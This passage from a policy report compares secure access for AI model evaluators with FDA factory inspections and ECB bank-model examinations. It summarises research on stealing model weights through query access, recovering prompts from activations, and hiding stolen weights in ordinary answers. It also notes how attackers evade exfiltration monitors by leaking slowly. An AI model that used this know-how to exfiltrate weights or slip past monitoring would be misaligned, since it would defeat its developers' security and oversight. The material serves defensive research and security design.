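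Li, Wang and colleagues confirmed the danger on two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026). They recovered close approximations of the weights for about a dollar's worth of queries, even though the system had shuffled the activations before releasing them.

Gradients can reveal a model with fewer requests. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that someone who can request gradients for chosen inputs can learn a simple two-layer network, and that the number of requests needed does not grow with the length of the input.

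Exported activations can expose the prompts as well. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes the activations as "a functionally lossless copy of the user's input", because an existing algorithm can reconstruct the text from one layer. Anyone who obtains the activations may therefore be able to read any customers' conversations or secret test questions in an evaluator's prompts.

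Most findings are much smaller. A simple probe is a single direction, a list of 16,384 numbers that takes up about 33 KB. The next table compares its size with the sizes of other things an evaluator might want to take from the example model.

| Item | Size | Time at 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| One probe direction | 33 KB | 5 minutes |
| A probe's scores for a million tokens | 2 MB | 5 hours |
| A full linear map from one layer to another | 537 MB | 54 days |
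| A sparse autoencoder with a million features | 66 GB | 18 years |
| The weights | 1 TB | 274 years |
| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | 900 years |

A sensible rule is to run the analysis where the weights are stored and release only small results that someone has inspected. Evaluators send in their code and get back scores, charts and reports. Activations, gradients and large tools such as autoencoders stay with the weights.

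*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, proposes the same layout. Fine-tuning and the study of model internals take place in isolated zones that also hold the weights. Hardware limits how much data can leave these zones, so the limit holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. Staff send less data by combining results or extracting only the necessary parts before anything leaves. According to the draft, developers need other controls if the outputs are not substantially smaller than the model.

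This layout would slow evaluators down. Researchers often change their code many times a day, and under the draft all code must be tested and digitally signed before it runs beside the weights. A fixed menu of approved operations would be quicker, but Thiergart and colleagues note that an attacker might combine permitted operations to extract weights, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Their standard is a first draft, aimed at 2028 or 2029, and nobody has yet shown that evaluators can work productively under it.

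Small results still need inspection, because a 33 KB file could contain any data of that size. The developer could check a probe by retraining it on the same data and confirming that the direction matches. An inspector employed by the developer might be tempted to hold back an embarrassing result, so the contract should limit the inspection to whether a file contains what the evaluator declared.

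### What a model's answers give away

Even black-box access reveals some information about the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary customer access to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000 to recover. This layer is exposed because it turns a fairly short list of activations into a score for every fragment in the vocabulary, which leaves a regular pattern in the scores. In the example model, which has a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, the final layer would contain 1.6 billion weights, or about 0.16% of the total.

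The deeper layers are harder to recover. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table could change without altering any output, so nobody could work out those weights from the outputs, however many queries they sent. Khilar did not prove that the same holds for realistic models.

Information about a model's weights can leak even when the developer hides the scores. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows how to recover the equivalent of a small model's whole output layer from the chosen tokens alone. The method uses a setting that lets users raise or lower the odds of particular tokens. Evaluators with AL2 access may have such a setting, so the developer should log its use.

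An outsider can also imitate a model without its weights by training another model on its answers. Egress limits offer little protection against this, because users are meant to receive the answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats such extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem, since each query looks plausible and evidence of an attack builds up only over many requests. An honest evaluator also sends thousands of systematic queries, so a monitor may need to know the test plan to distinguish the evaluator from an attacker. It is hard to say which defences work best. Liu (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, built a common benchmark for six attacks and ten defences because earlier studies had tested them under such different conditions.

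An attacker who controls the server could hide stolen weights in the wording of ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose detecting this by rerunning the same prompts on a trusted machine and comparing the results. They estimate that, for a 1 TB model on a service that sends out about 1,000 GB a day, the check would increase the time needed to steal the weights undetected from about one day to more than 200.

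*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) added a statistical test that accumulates evidence across answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%. The test took a median of 6 to 14 answers to catch attackers who did not know the server's random seed. Attackers who knew the seed could avoid detection by leaking slowly. On one model, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected for 250 answers.

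At that rate, leaking the uncompressed 1 TB model would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400. This monitoring can protect the weights but miss the leak of a small secret, so keys and passwords should not be on the machine that answers the evaluator's prompts. The test also depends on prompts resembling those used to calibrate it. Evaluators often send unusual prompts, so the developer would probably have to recalibrate the test for those prompts.

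### Leaks that egress limits do not stop

Limiting network traffic does not stop a person from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized 1 TB drive. Brown and colleagues therefore exclude physical insiders from their calculations. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights, but in 2025 it still listed sophisticated insiders among the threats it needed to handle better. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

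Someone who steals an evaluator's login may not need the weights, because they can use the model where it is, perhaps with the safety filters off if the evaluation required that. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically. Expiring credentials would also prevent access from continuing after the contract ends.

Fine-tuning creates a second model for the developer to guard, and it may be more dangerous than the first. If an evaluator removes a model's refusals to measure what it can do, the copy will help anyone who gains access to it. The full copy is as large as the original, but the changes alone can be tiny. One common method stores the change to a large table of weights as two thin tables. For a table of 16,384 by 16,384 weights, these could total about 1 MB, well under a limit of 10 MB a day. The changes are useless without the original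 weights, but a thief who already had those weights could apply the changes at once. The developer should therefore keep fine-tuned copies and their changes with the original weights, and delete the copies and changes when the evaluation ends.

Egress limits also cannot stop evaluators from remembering what they read about a developer's training methods. Hurel and colleagues suggest approving access to such material only where the evaluator needs to know it. The developer must rely on duties of secrecy to protect whatever the evaluator has to read.

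## Inspecting a drug factory

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enter a drug factory, read its trade secrets and leave with copies of them. The FDA relies on duties of secrecy to protect what they bring back. Some inspections are routine, some check a factory before the FDA approves a new drug, and others follow up a complaint or a suspected fault.

### The right to enter

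Inspectors get their powers from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 374). After presenting credentials and a written notice, they may enter a drug factory at any reasonable time. They may examine its equipment, materials and labels, and "all things therein" that bear on whether its drugs break the law. That phrase covers records, processes and controls, so a company cannot cite secrecy to avoid showing how it makes a drug.

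Inspections under the law do not cover financial data, prices, sales figures other than shipments, or most personnel files, although inspectors can check whether technical staff are qualified. Research data is also excluded, unless other rules require drug makers to report it or keep it for inspection.

FDA inspectors normally need no warrant, because US law allows warrantless inspections in industries that the government has long supervised closely. If a company delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the FDA may treat its drugs as adulterated, which makes them illegal to sell even if nothing is wrong with them. Refusal can also be a crime, and inspectors can return with a warrant. The FDA cannot force a foreign factory to admit inspectors, but it can stop the factory's drugs at the US border.

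### A visit, step by step

FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2026* (2026) covers a visit from preparation to the closing meeting. Inspectors first read the factory's earlier inspection reports, complaints and recalls. On arrival, they find the most senior person on site, show their credentials, hand over a notice of inspection (Form 482) and explain why they have come. They do not use the form abroad.

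Inspectors tour the site as early as possible to learn how the process works and where its records come from. They also look at areas where problems tend to occur, such as those for returned goods, reworked products and investigations of failed batches. They usually watch sterile rooms from outside, since a visitor could contaminate them. If someone has complained that workers fill in production records after the fact, the inspectors may go straight to the production line, before the opening meeting, to see whether workers write things down as they happen.

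Inspectors then compare the records with what they saw. Suppose the factory's laboratory reports that a batch contains 99% of the labelled dose. That figure is based on a weighing record, the measuring instrument's original data file and the analyst's notes, all dated. Someone who reads only the report cannot tell whether the analyst got 99% on the first attempt or ran the test five times and kept the best result. The instrument's files may show all five attempts. Inspectors sometimes hold paper records up to the light to read what is under the correction fluid.

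With few exceptions, inspectors have the company's staff operate its computers. They ask the staff to run a query, watch them do it, and request a copy of the data and the settings that produced it. This protects the company's records from accidental changes, but it means that the inspected company produces the evidence. The FDA therefore tells inspectors to assume that nobody has validated the query, and to check that a programming error has not left anything out.

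Inspectors interview staff to find out who could have detected, prevented or corrected a fault. They meet managers at least once a day to discuss findings, which gives the company a chance to clear up misunderstandings early. Inspectors must not volunteer information about other companies and should ignore casual questions about competitors. They refuse to sign the company's confidentiality letters because they already have a legal duty of secrecy.

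Inspectors seldom test the drugs. The FDA tells them to collect physical samples only when a sample would help confirm a suspected violation, or when a supervisor or the assignment calls for one. Even if a sample passes, the FDA can still act on well-documented faults in the process. Focusing on the process makes sense for mass-produced drugs, because testing a tablet destroys it and covers only that tablet, whereas a badly cleaned machine can spoil any batch that passes through it.

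### From Form 483 to an import ban

Before leaving, the inspectors give the company Form 483, a signed list of the faults they found. They rank the faults by importance and state how common each one was, for example "two out of 50 records". They leave out opinions and do not call anything a violation, since the agency decides later whether it is one. They raise doubtful or minor points only in conversation.

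Section 704 requires a written list only for signs of filth or insanitary conditions. In practice, inspectors also list faulty manufacturing and poor record-keeping. The company can dispute an observation on the spot or reply in writing, and a reply within 15 business days may influence what the agency does next.

The FDA then puts the inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the inspectors found no significant faults. "Voluntary action indicated" means they found faults that the FDA leaves the company to fix itself. "Official action indicated" means the faults are serious enough for the FDA to step in, often by demanding corrections in a warning letter. The FDA can also ask a court to seize products or stop production, and it can put a foreign factory on import alert, which lets officials hold its drugs at the border without examining each shipment.

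The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Drug Safety* (2024) found that the share of inspections ending in the most serious class rose from 13% in fiscal year 2019 to 30% in 2021, but the number of inspections in that class did not rise. During the pandemic, the FDA had cut back routine visits and kept more of the visits prompted by a specific suspicion. A high failure rate may therefore show only that inspectors chose suspicious factories.

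### What inspectors can copy, and what companies dispute

| Material | What an inspector can do on a routine visit |
|---|---|
| Production, quality-control and shipping records | Read and copy them, including trade secrets |
| The company's databases | Watch staff run queries, and take copies of the results |
| Sterile rooms | Usually watch from outside |
| Prices, finances and most personnel files | Nothing, because section 704 excludes them |
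| Photographs of the factory | Take them, according to the FDA; some companies object |
| Reports of the company's internal audits | Normally not read them |

Section 704 does not mention photographs. The FDA regards them as part of an inspection and tells inspectors not to ask permission. If a company objects, inspectors can cite *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress need not list every technique an agency may use. That case concerned aerial photographs taken by the Environmental Protection Agency, so a company can argue that it does not settle whether inspectors may take photographs inside a factory. If the company still refuses, the FDA's lawyers contact the company's lawyers. The inspectors keep any pictures they have already taken.

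Under a long-standing policy, the FDA does not normally read a company's reports on its own quality audits during routine inspections, though it may ask for written confirmation that the audits took place. It can seek the reports in some other cases, such as an investigation into a particular fault. The argument for the policy is that auditors write more frankly when they do not expect a regulator to read their reports. The drawback is that inspectors may spend days searching for a fault that the company has already documented.

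A similar rule would hamper AI evaluators, because a developer's internal test reports may be the quickest way for them to find out where to look. A compromise would be to let evaluators read the reports on the premises but not copy them.

### Inspecting by records and video

Since 2012, the FDA has also been able to demand a drug factory's records without a visit. Section 704(a)(4) lets it request anything it could have inspected on site, "in advance of or in lieu of an inspection". The agency must describe the records it wants and give a reason. The company must then supply them within a reasonable time at its own expense.

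Before the pandemic, the FDA used this power sparingly, for instance to check ten factories in places under travel warnings. After it suspended most inspections in March 2020, it used records requests extensively. In April 2021 it published guidance on live evaluations, in which inspectors watch a video stream from the factory, share screens and question staff. The FDA used these evaluations much less often than records requests, according to GAO, and companies could decline them.

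Records requests caught problems, some of which led to import alerts that inspectors later had to follow up with factory visits. The requests work best when a fault has left evidence in a document the company knows it must keep. They are much less effective when a company leaves out a damaging file, because the inspector cannot search the remaining files. Video has the same limitation because a company employee holds the camera. A remote inspector also cannot easily stop a worker in a corridor and ask what is in an unlabelled box.

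The FDA can also accept a report from a foreign regulator that it trusts. In fiscal year 2023, it used almost 200 reports by European regulators on factories in their own countries instead of inspecting those factories itself. The quality of foreign reports varies. One regulator, which had no agreement with the FDA to recognize its inspections, sent a three-page report with so little detail that the FDA could not use it. By 2023, the FDA had returned mainly to physical inspections and planned to keep the remote methods for narrower purposes.

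### How much difference notice makes

FDA inspectors almost always arrive unannounced at US drug factories. The agency has generally given factories abroad up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA*. Notice makes it easier to arrange visas, interpreters and access, but it also gives a factory time to repair machines or rewrite records.

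The FDA has tried unannounced inspections abroad twice. According to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), the first attempt began in 2014 and was suspended in 2015. The current pilot, in India and China, began inspections in March 2022. The FDA plans about 250 unannounced inspections and 250 with at least eight weeks' notice, and will compare their findings, cost and duration. "Unannounced" includes visits with up to 72 hours' notice, although some factories get less than an hour.

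By May 2024, the FDA had started 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Travel restrictions and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security had slowed the work. Unannounced inspections cost more because the FDA sends two inspectors for safety instead of the usual one.

An internal review of the first phase in India found that the practical problems were manageable. Inspectors twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there, which caused no difficulty. One factory had gone out of business and another was not ready for inspection, so the inspectors went to a different factory the next day. These findings do not show whether surprise visits catch more faults. The FDA was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain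 challenged*.

In May 2025, before the pilot had finished, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. It pointed out that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign companies received notice. That gap is a good reason to inspect foreign factories closely, but it does not measure the effect of notice, because foreign and domestic factories differ in many other ways and the FDA selects factories for routine inspection partly by risk. RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections* noted that the agency gave few details of how the expansion would work.

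Some evidence suggests that inspections can identify factories with poor quality. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared FDA inspection results at medical device plants with later product recalls. Bad results predicted recalls, but less reliably when the same inspector had visited the plant before. The study did not cover drug plants, and it does not show that inspections improve quality. It supports the FDA's advice to send a different inspector after several clean results in a row.

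### Too few experienced inspectors

The right to enter a factory is of little use without inspectors available to visit it. The FDA made 1,671 drug inspections in fiscal year 2019, 365 in 2021 and 1,065 in 2023. Its list of factories subject to inspection had 4,743 entries in January 2024, so the 2023 total was about 22 inspections for every 100 factories. The pandemic increased the number of factories that inspectors had never visited or had not visited for five years. Inspecting them takes inspectors away from factories that the FDA considers more dangerous.

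Hiring has not solved the FDA's shortage of drug inspectors. GAO found that between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into its main group of about 230 drug inspectors and lost the same number. Vacancies across all its drug inspectors doubled from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Seven of the nine posts in the China office were empty.

Many inspectors moved to other FDA jobs with less travel. One had spent 41 hours traveling to an inspection in China. New recruits need two or three years' experience before they can inspect foreign factories alone, and senior inspectors have to train them, which further reduces the number of inspections.

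GAO recommended that the FDA deal with the travel and workload that cause inspectors to leave, but the FDA had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*. The government had proposed to cut the agency's staff by about 3,500 but had not published details of how many had left.

People can die when a factory is inspected too late. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating an outbreak of drug-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops, in which some patients died and some lost vision. Its inspectors then found that the factory had not followed procedures for preventing contamination. An inspection before the outbreak might have caught the problem.

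### Ranbaxy's falsified data

Ranbaxy was an Indian company that sold generic drugs in the United States and many other countries. In 2004 its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked a colleague, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data behind its products. Thakur concluded that the company had invented or manipulated data for more than 200 products. Kumar took the findings to the company's directors and left soon afterwards. Thakur resigned in 2005 and wrote to the FDA, at first under a false name.

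Much of the fraud concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its strength. A company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. At Ranbaxy's factory in Dewas, staff ran some tests weeks or months after the dates the company reported to the FDA. They ran others, which should have been months apart, on the same day or within a few days of each other. A reviewer in Washington who saw only the company's table of results would have found a plausible result for every date.

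The FDA inspected another Ranbaxy factory, at Paonta Sahib, in February 2006. It found that staff had not kept raw test data and that refrigerators contained samples nobody had properly logged. Refrigeration can distort a stability test because cold slows the decay that the test is supposed to measure. The FDA sent a warning letter that June but took much longer to establish fraud. It blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in September 2008, and in February 2009 it announced that the company had falsified data from Paonta Sahib in its drug applications. In 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

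The FDA approved Ranbaxy's applications for years without detecting the fraud, which began to emerge only because an insider came forward. Inspectors saw important clues once they knew where to look. A records request probably would not have revealed the refrigerators, because the samples were missing from the records. The clearest evidence was the internal report that the directors had already seen, which a routine inspection would not normally have uncovered.

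Punishment did not end the practice either. In January 2014, inspectors at Ranbaxy's factory in Toansa found that staff had retested failing materials until they passed and had not reported the failures.

### What would work at an AI developer

An evaluator at an AI company could look for the same kinds of tricks. A developer that reports one safety score may have run the test several times with different settings. The evaluator should ask for the log of every run, including abandoned ones, and compare its dates with those in the report. Engineers can explain why a run is missing, and interviewing them separately makes it harder for them to agree on a false explanation. These checks require outside-the-box access to logs and staff, but no copy of the weights.

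The FDA's practice of having the company's staff operate the computers also suits a developer that wants to keep evaluators away from the weights. But an engineer could run a different test from the one requested, by mistake or on purpose. To guard against this, evaluators could supply their own code, watch it run and record the settings. They could also slip in a few tests whose results they already know, such as one on a public model that they have scored themselves.

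Unlike FDA inspectors, AI evaluators should repeat the developer's tests as well as check its procedures. A drug inspector cannot repeat a past production run, so old records are often the only evidence of how a batch was made. An evaluator can give the same saved model the same prompt again, and with the same settings and random seed the answer should be very close to the original. If the evaluator cannot reproduce the developer's reported score, they have found a discrepancy without having to prove that anyone altered a file.

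Surprise is more useful for some parts of such a visit than others. The developer needs advance notice of white-box tests, which take computing power and engineers to set up, but it doesn't need weeks of notice to show an evaluator its existing logs. An agreement could schedule the tests but let the evaluator request records or interview staff on the day. The developer would then have less time to tidy up the evidence, and the evaluator would not lose days waiting for the tests to be set up.

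## Examining a bank's models on the bank's premises

A bank supervisor can ask a bank to run its risk model again, whereas a drug inspector cannot repeat last month's production run. Like an AI model, a risk model is a calculation stored on its owner's computers, so a supervisor can check the data behind it, change the inputs and see how the output changes. Supervisors also always have a reason to be suspicious, because a bank saves money when its model underestimates risk.

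### How a model sets the bank's own capital

Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors require it to equal at least 8% of the bank's *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 and needs €4 of capital. Banks with permission to use their own models calculate these weights themselves.

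For home loans, the Basel formula for the capital needed per euro lent is

L × [N((N⁻¹(p) + √R · N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − p].

Here p is the bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and L is the share of the loan the bank would lose if that happened. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and the rules fix it at 0.15 for mortgages. N is the cumulative normal distribution and N⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula estimates how many borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, then subtracts the defaults of an average year.

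Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion and L is 20%. The bank needs about €20 million of capital if its model estimates p at 1%, but about €12.5 million for the same loans if the estimate is 0.5%.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) looked for this bias in German loan records. German banks began moving to model-based rules in 2007, one portfolio at a time, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the older fixed weights. On the modelled loans, actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The period included the financial crisis, when even an unbiased model might have underestimated defaults. But the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated.

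### The right to examine "all the affairs of the bank"

The main US law that gives bank examiners their powers is broad enough to cover risk models without mentioning them. The law, which dates back to 1864 (12 U.S.C. 481), lets examiners of national banks make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its staff under oath. If a company affiliated with the bank refuses to be examined, the bank can face a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and may forfeit its right to operate. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the agency that supervises national banks (the OCC), can publish the examination report if the bank ignores the report's recommendations for 120 days.

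U.S. law (12 U.S.C. 1820(d)) requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. Under the 2019 rules of the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, the interval could be extended to 18 months for a well-capitalised bank with less than $3 billion in assets that met certain other conditions. These examinations cover the whole bank, so examiners may not look closely at a particular model for several years.

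In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks directly. For each inspection, it must issue a formal decision stating the subject and purpose. Inspectors can then demand any document or explanation within that scope and question staff of any rank.

### A locked room and read-only access

The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) describes the working conditions in detail. In June 2026, the ECB said it expected to publish a revised version by the end of the year.

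The bank usually gets a few weeks' notice, and must get at least five working days unless the ECB decides that the inspection must be unannounced. The bank provides a lockable room near the departments under inspection, with a workstation for each inspector, telephones and internet access. Inspectors can read all the relevant computer systems and databases but must not accept any access that would let them change documents or data. This protects the bank from accidental changes and protects the evidence, since the bank cannot blame a discrepancy on an inspector's mistake.

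Inspectors follow the bank's rules on data protection and building access unless these obstruct the work. They may copy documents and take the copies away, so the bank depends on their duty of secrecy. Outside consultants on the team sign individual confidentiality agreements. The head of the inspection cannot come from the team that supervises the bank day to day, which reduces the risk that familiarity will soften the findings.

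Inspectors typically spend four to 16 weeks on site, according to *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026). The average time from the opening meeting to the final report was 29 weeks in 2026, down from 33 the year before.

### From an inventory to a capital add-on

A model examination usually starts with the bank's inventory, a list of the models it uses or is developing. Examiners choose models that affect large sums or help set the bank's capital. If they find an important model that is not on the list, that suggests the bank does not control its models well.

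Inspectors then read the documentation, which should explain the data, assumptions and design choices well enough for another expert to question them. They interview staff and follow the process from start to finish to check that the bank does what its documents describe. At least two inspectors attend any significant interview, so a finding does not depend on one person's memory of what an employee said.

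Examiners next read the reports of the bank's validators, employees who test models that their colleagues built. Validators check whether a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what later happened, and monitor whether it is getting worse. Examiners want to know what the validators objected to and whether anyone fixed it.

Examiners also repeat some of the work themselves. They check a sample of loan files, recalculate figures from the underlying data and may ask the bank's customers or trading partners to confirm what they owe. They can also ask the bank to run its model under past or hypothetical market conditions. In the mortgage example, the bank may have recorded 500 defaults among 100,000 borrowers. A sample of files might show that it left out borrowers whose loans it had renegotiated because they could not pay. If a full recount finds 1,000 defaults, p rises from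 0.5% to 1% and the bank needs another €7.5 million of capital.

The ECB's inspectors grade each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact) and give the bank two weeks to comment on the draft report. The ECB can then forbid the bank to use the model for certain loans, raise one of the model's estimates or add to the capital it calculates. These "limitations", as the ECB calls them, can apply at once while the bank spends a year or more repairing the model. Because they stay in place until the bank resolves the problem, they give it a reason to work quickly.

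### What 200 investigations found

The largest test of this method began in 2016, when the ECB launched a review of the models that banks used to set their capital. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019, according to an ECB newsletter (2021). The ECB's project report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them in the two most serious grades.

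| What the model estimates | Investigations with at least one serious finding |
|---|---|
| Chance of default, for loans to households and small firms | 67% on this estimate |
| Loss after default, for the same kinds of loans | 95% of those that reviewed this estimate |
| Losses on the bank's trading | About 60% on the main method |
| Losses if a trading partner fails | 60% on validation and governance |

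The resulting measures and approved model changes added an estimated 12%, or about €275 billion, to the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, that corresponds to €22 billion of extra capital. About three quarters of the 253 decisions that followed contained at least one limitation.

The ECB (2021) said the review found that banks held more risk than they had estimated. The evidence for this is a little weaker than it sounds, because some findings concerned practices that a bank's previous national supervisor had accepted under a different interpretation of the rules. The extra €275 billion also reflects how cautious the ECB thought the models should be, rather than later losses. The ECB concluded that the banks could keep using their models, but very few banks passed a close examination of their models for estimating losses after default,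 which they already had permission to use.

### Effective challenge and the London Whale

Supervisors cannot rebuild every model in a large bank, so they rely heavily on the bank's validators. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC set out what they expected of this work in guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

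Less than a year later, JPMorgan showed what happens without it. The bank's Chief Investment Office in London had built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies fail to repay their debts. The trades became known as the "London Whale". The office measured its risk with *value-at-risk* (VaR), the daily loss the bank expected to exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012, the position pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for several days, and managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million.

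At the end of that month, the office switched to a new VaR model. Its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate investigations subcommittee, 2013) reports that the bank had told the OCC by email that the new model would cut the figure by 44%. The OCC did not ask why at the time. Over the first quarter, the portfolio's face value roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

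JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff ran the new model by copying and pasting data through a chain of spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. This error probably halved the volatility the model measured.

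The model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The bank's reviewers did only limited testing against past results, and the inquiry found some evidence that pressure from the investment office had made them hurry. In May 2012, the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. It eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on the trades.

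A better VaR model would not necessarily have prevented the loss, since the traders were breaching other risk limits too. But running both models on the same positions showed immediately that the new one's risk estimate was half the old one's. Anyone who asked for the calculations behind that difference and repeated a few by hand could have found the faulty formula.

### The 2026 US guidance and what it leaves out

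On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge, along with inventories, documentation and validation, but left more of the detail to the banks. For instance, a bank may need to do little more than identify and monitor an unimportant model. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

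The agencies stated that the guidance is not enforceable and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The FDIC put the promise slightly more narrowly in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), saying that non-compliance "alone" would not bring criticism. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the examiners' handbook booklet on the subject.

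A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The agencies' stated reason is that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that new technology might need a different approach. She expects banks' other risk controls to cover generative and agentic AI in the meantime. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

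The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that rules written for statistical models fitted chatbots badly and slowed their careful use, but criticizes the agencies for removing the old framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI, but the bank has no agreed standard for an adequate answer. This criticism of the timing seems fair, since the agencies could have kept a few basic expectations, such as a model inventory, while they worked out the rest.

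European supervisors have taken a different course for the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the ECB added expectations in 2025 that machine-learning models used for this purpose be explainable enough and perform well enough to justify their complexity. These expectations would probably keep a large language model out of a capital calculation, but they do not apply to a bank's customer-service chatbot.

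SR 26-2 also acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methods behind a model it buys, because the vendor treats them as proprietary. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design, check its predictions and monitor whether it remains suitable. A bank in this position has something close to black-box access, and its supervisor can learn little more about the model by visiting the bank.

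### Testing a model without opening it

One way bank supervisors test a model from the outside is to give many banks the same imaginary portfolio of loans or trades and compare the answers. The European Banking Authority publishes such comparisons every year, and a bank with an unusually low estimate has to explain it. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, estimated from a similar exercise that differences between models could move some banks' capital ratios two percentage points up or down from a 10% benchmark. These comparisons can identify a bank that differs from the others, but not an error that all the banks share. A bank may also treat a known test portfolio more carefully than its real loans.

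Real loans can serve as a common test when several banks lend to the same company. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared US banks' default estimates for shared borrowers and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. They could make this comparison without knowing the true risk because the banks were all estimating the same thing.

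Supervisors can also compare a bank's forecasts with its results. Under the Basel rules for trading models, a bank reports its value-at-risk (VaR), a threshold that its daily losses should exceed on only 1% of days, or about 2.5 times in 250 trading days. If losses exceed the threshold five or more times, the bank's capital requirement starts to rise. This test requires no access to the model, but it is not very sensitive. A bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of reaching five by bad luck, while a bank whose losses exceed the threshold on 2% of days has about a 44% chance of staying below five.

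In its annual stress tests, the Federal Reserve collects detailed data on large banks' loans and uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. For years, it withheld the full details of these models so that banks could not arrange their portfolios to suit them. Using its own models keeps a bank's optimistic model from influencing the estimate, but wrong data from the bank could distort it, so someone still has to check the loan files.

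*Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) recommends that supervisors rely more on outside tests when banks use AI. Banks often rent AI models that change continually and that even the banks cannot fully inspect. Under the paper's proposal, supervisors would build a growing library of their own test cases from past incidents and complaints, and run them on every important AI system in banking. The paper also suggests using pairs of loan applications that differ only in a detail hinting at, say, the applicant's race. Its case against inspection is strong for a bank that rents a model, but weaker for the developer, who can save a fixed version and run it again.

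### Whether visits change what banks do

Supervisors tend to visit banks they already worry about, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected banks would be misleading. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where chance or an administrative decision determined which banks were inspected.

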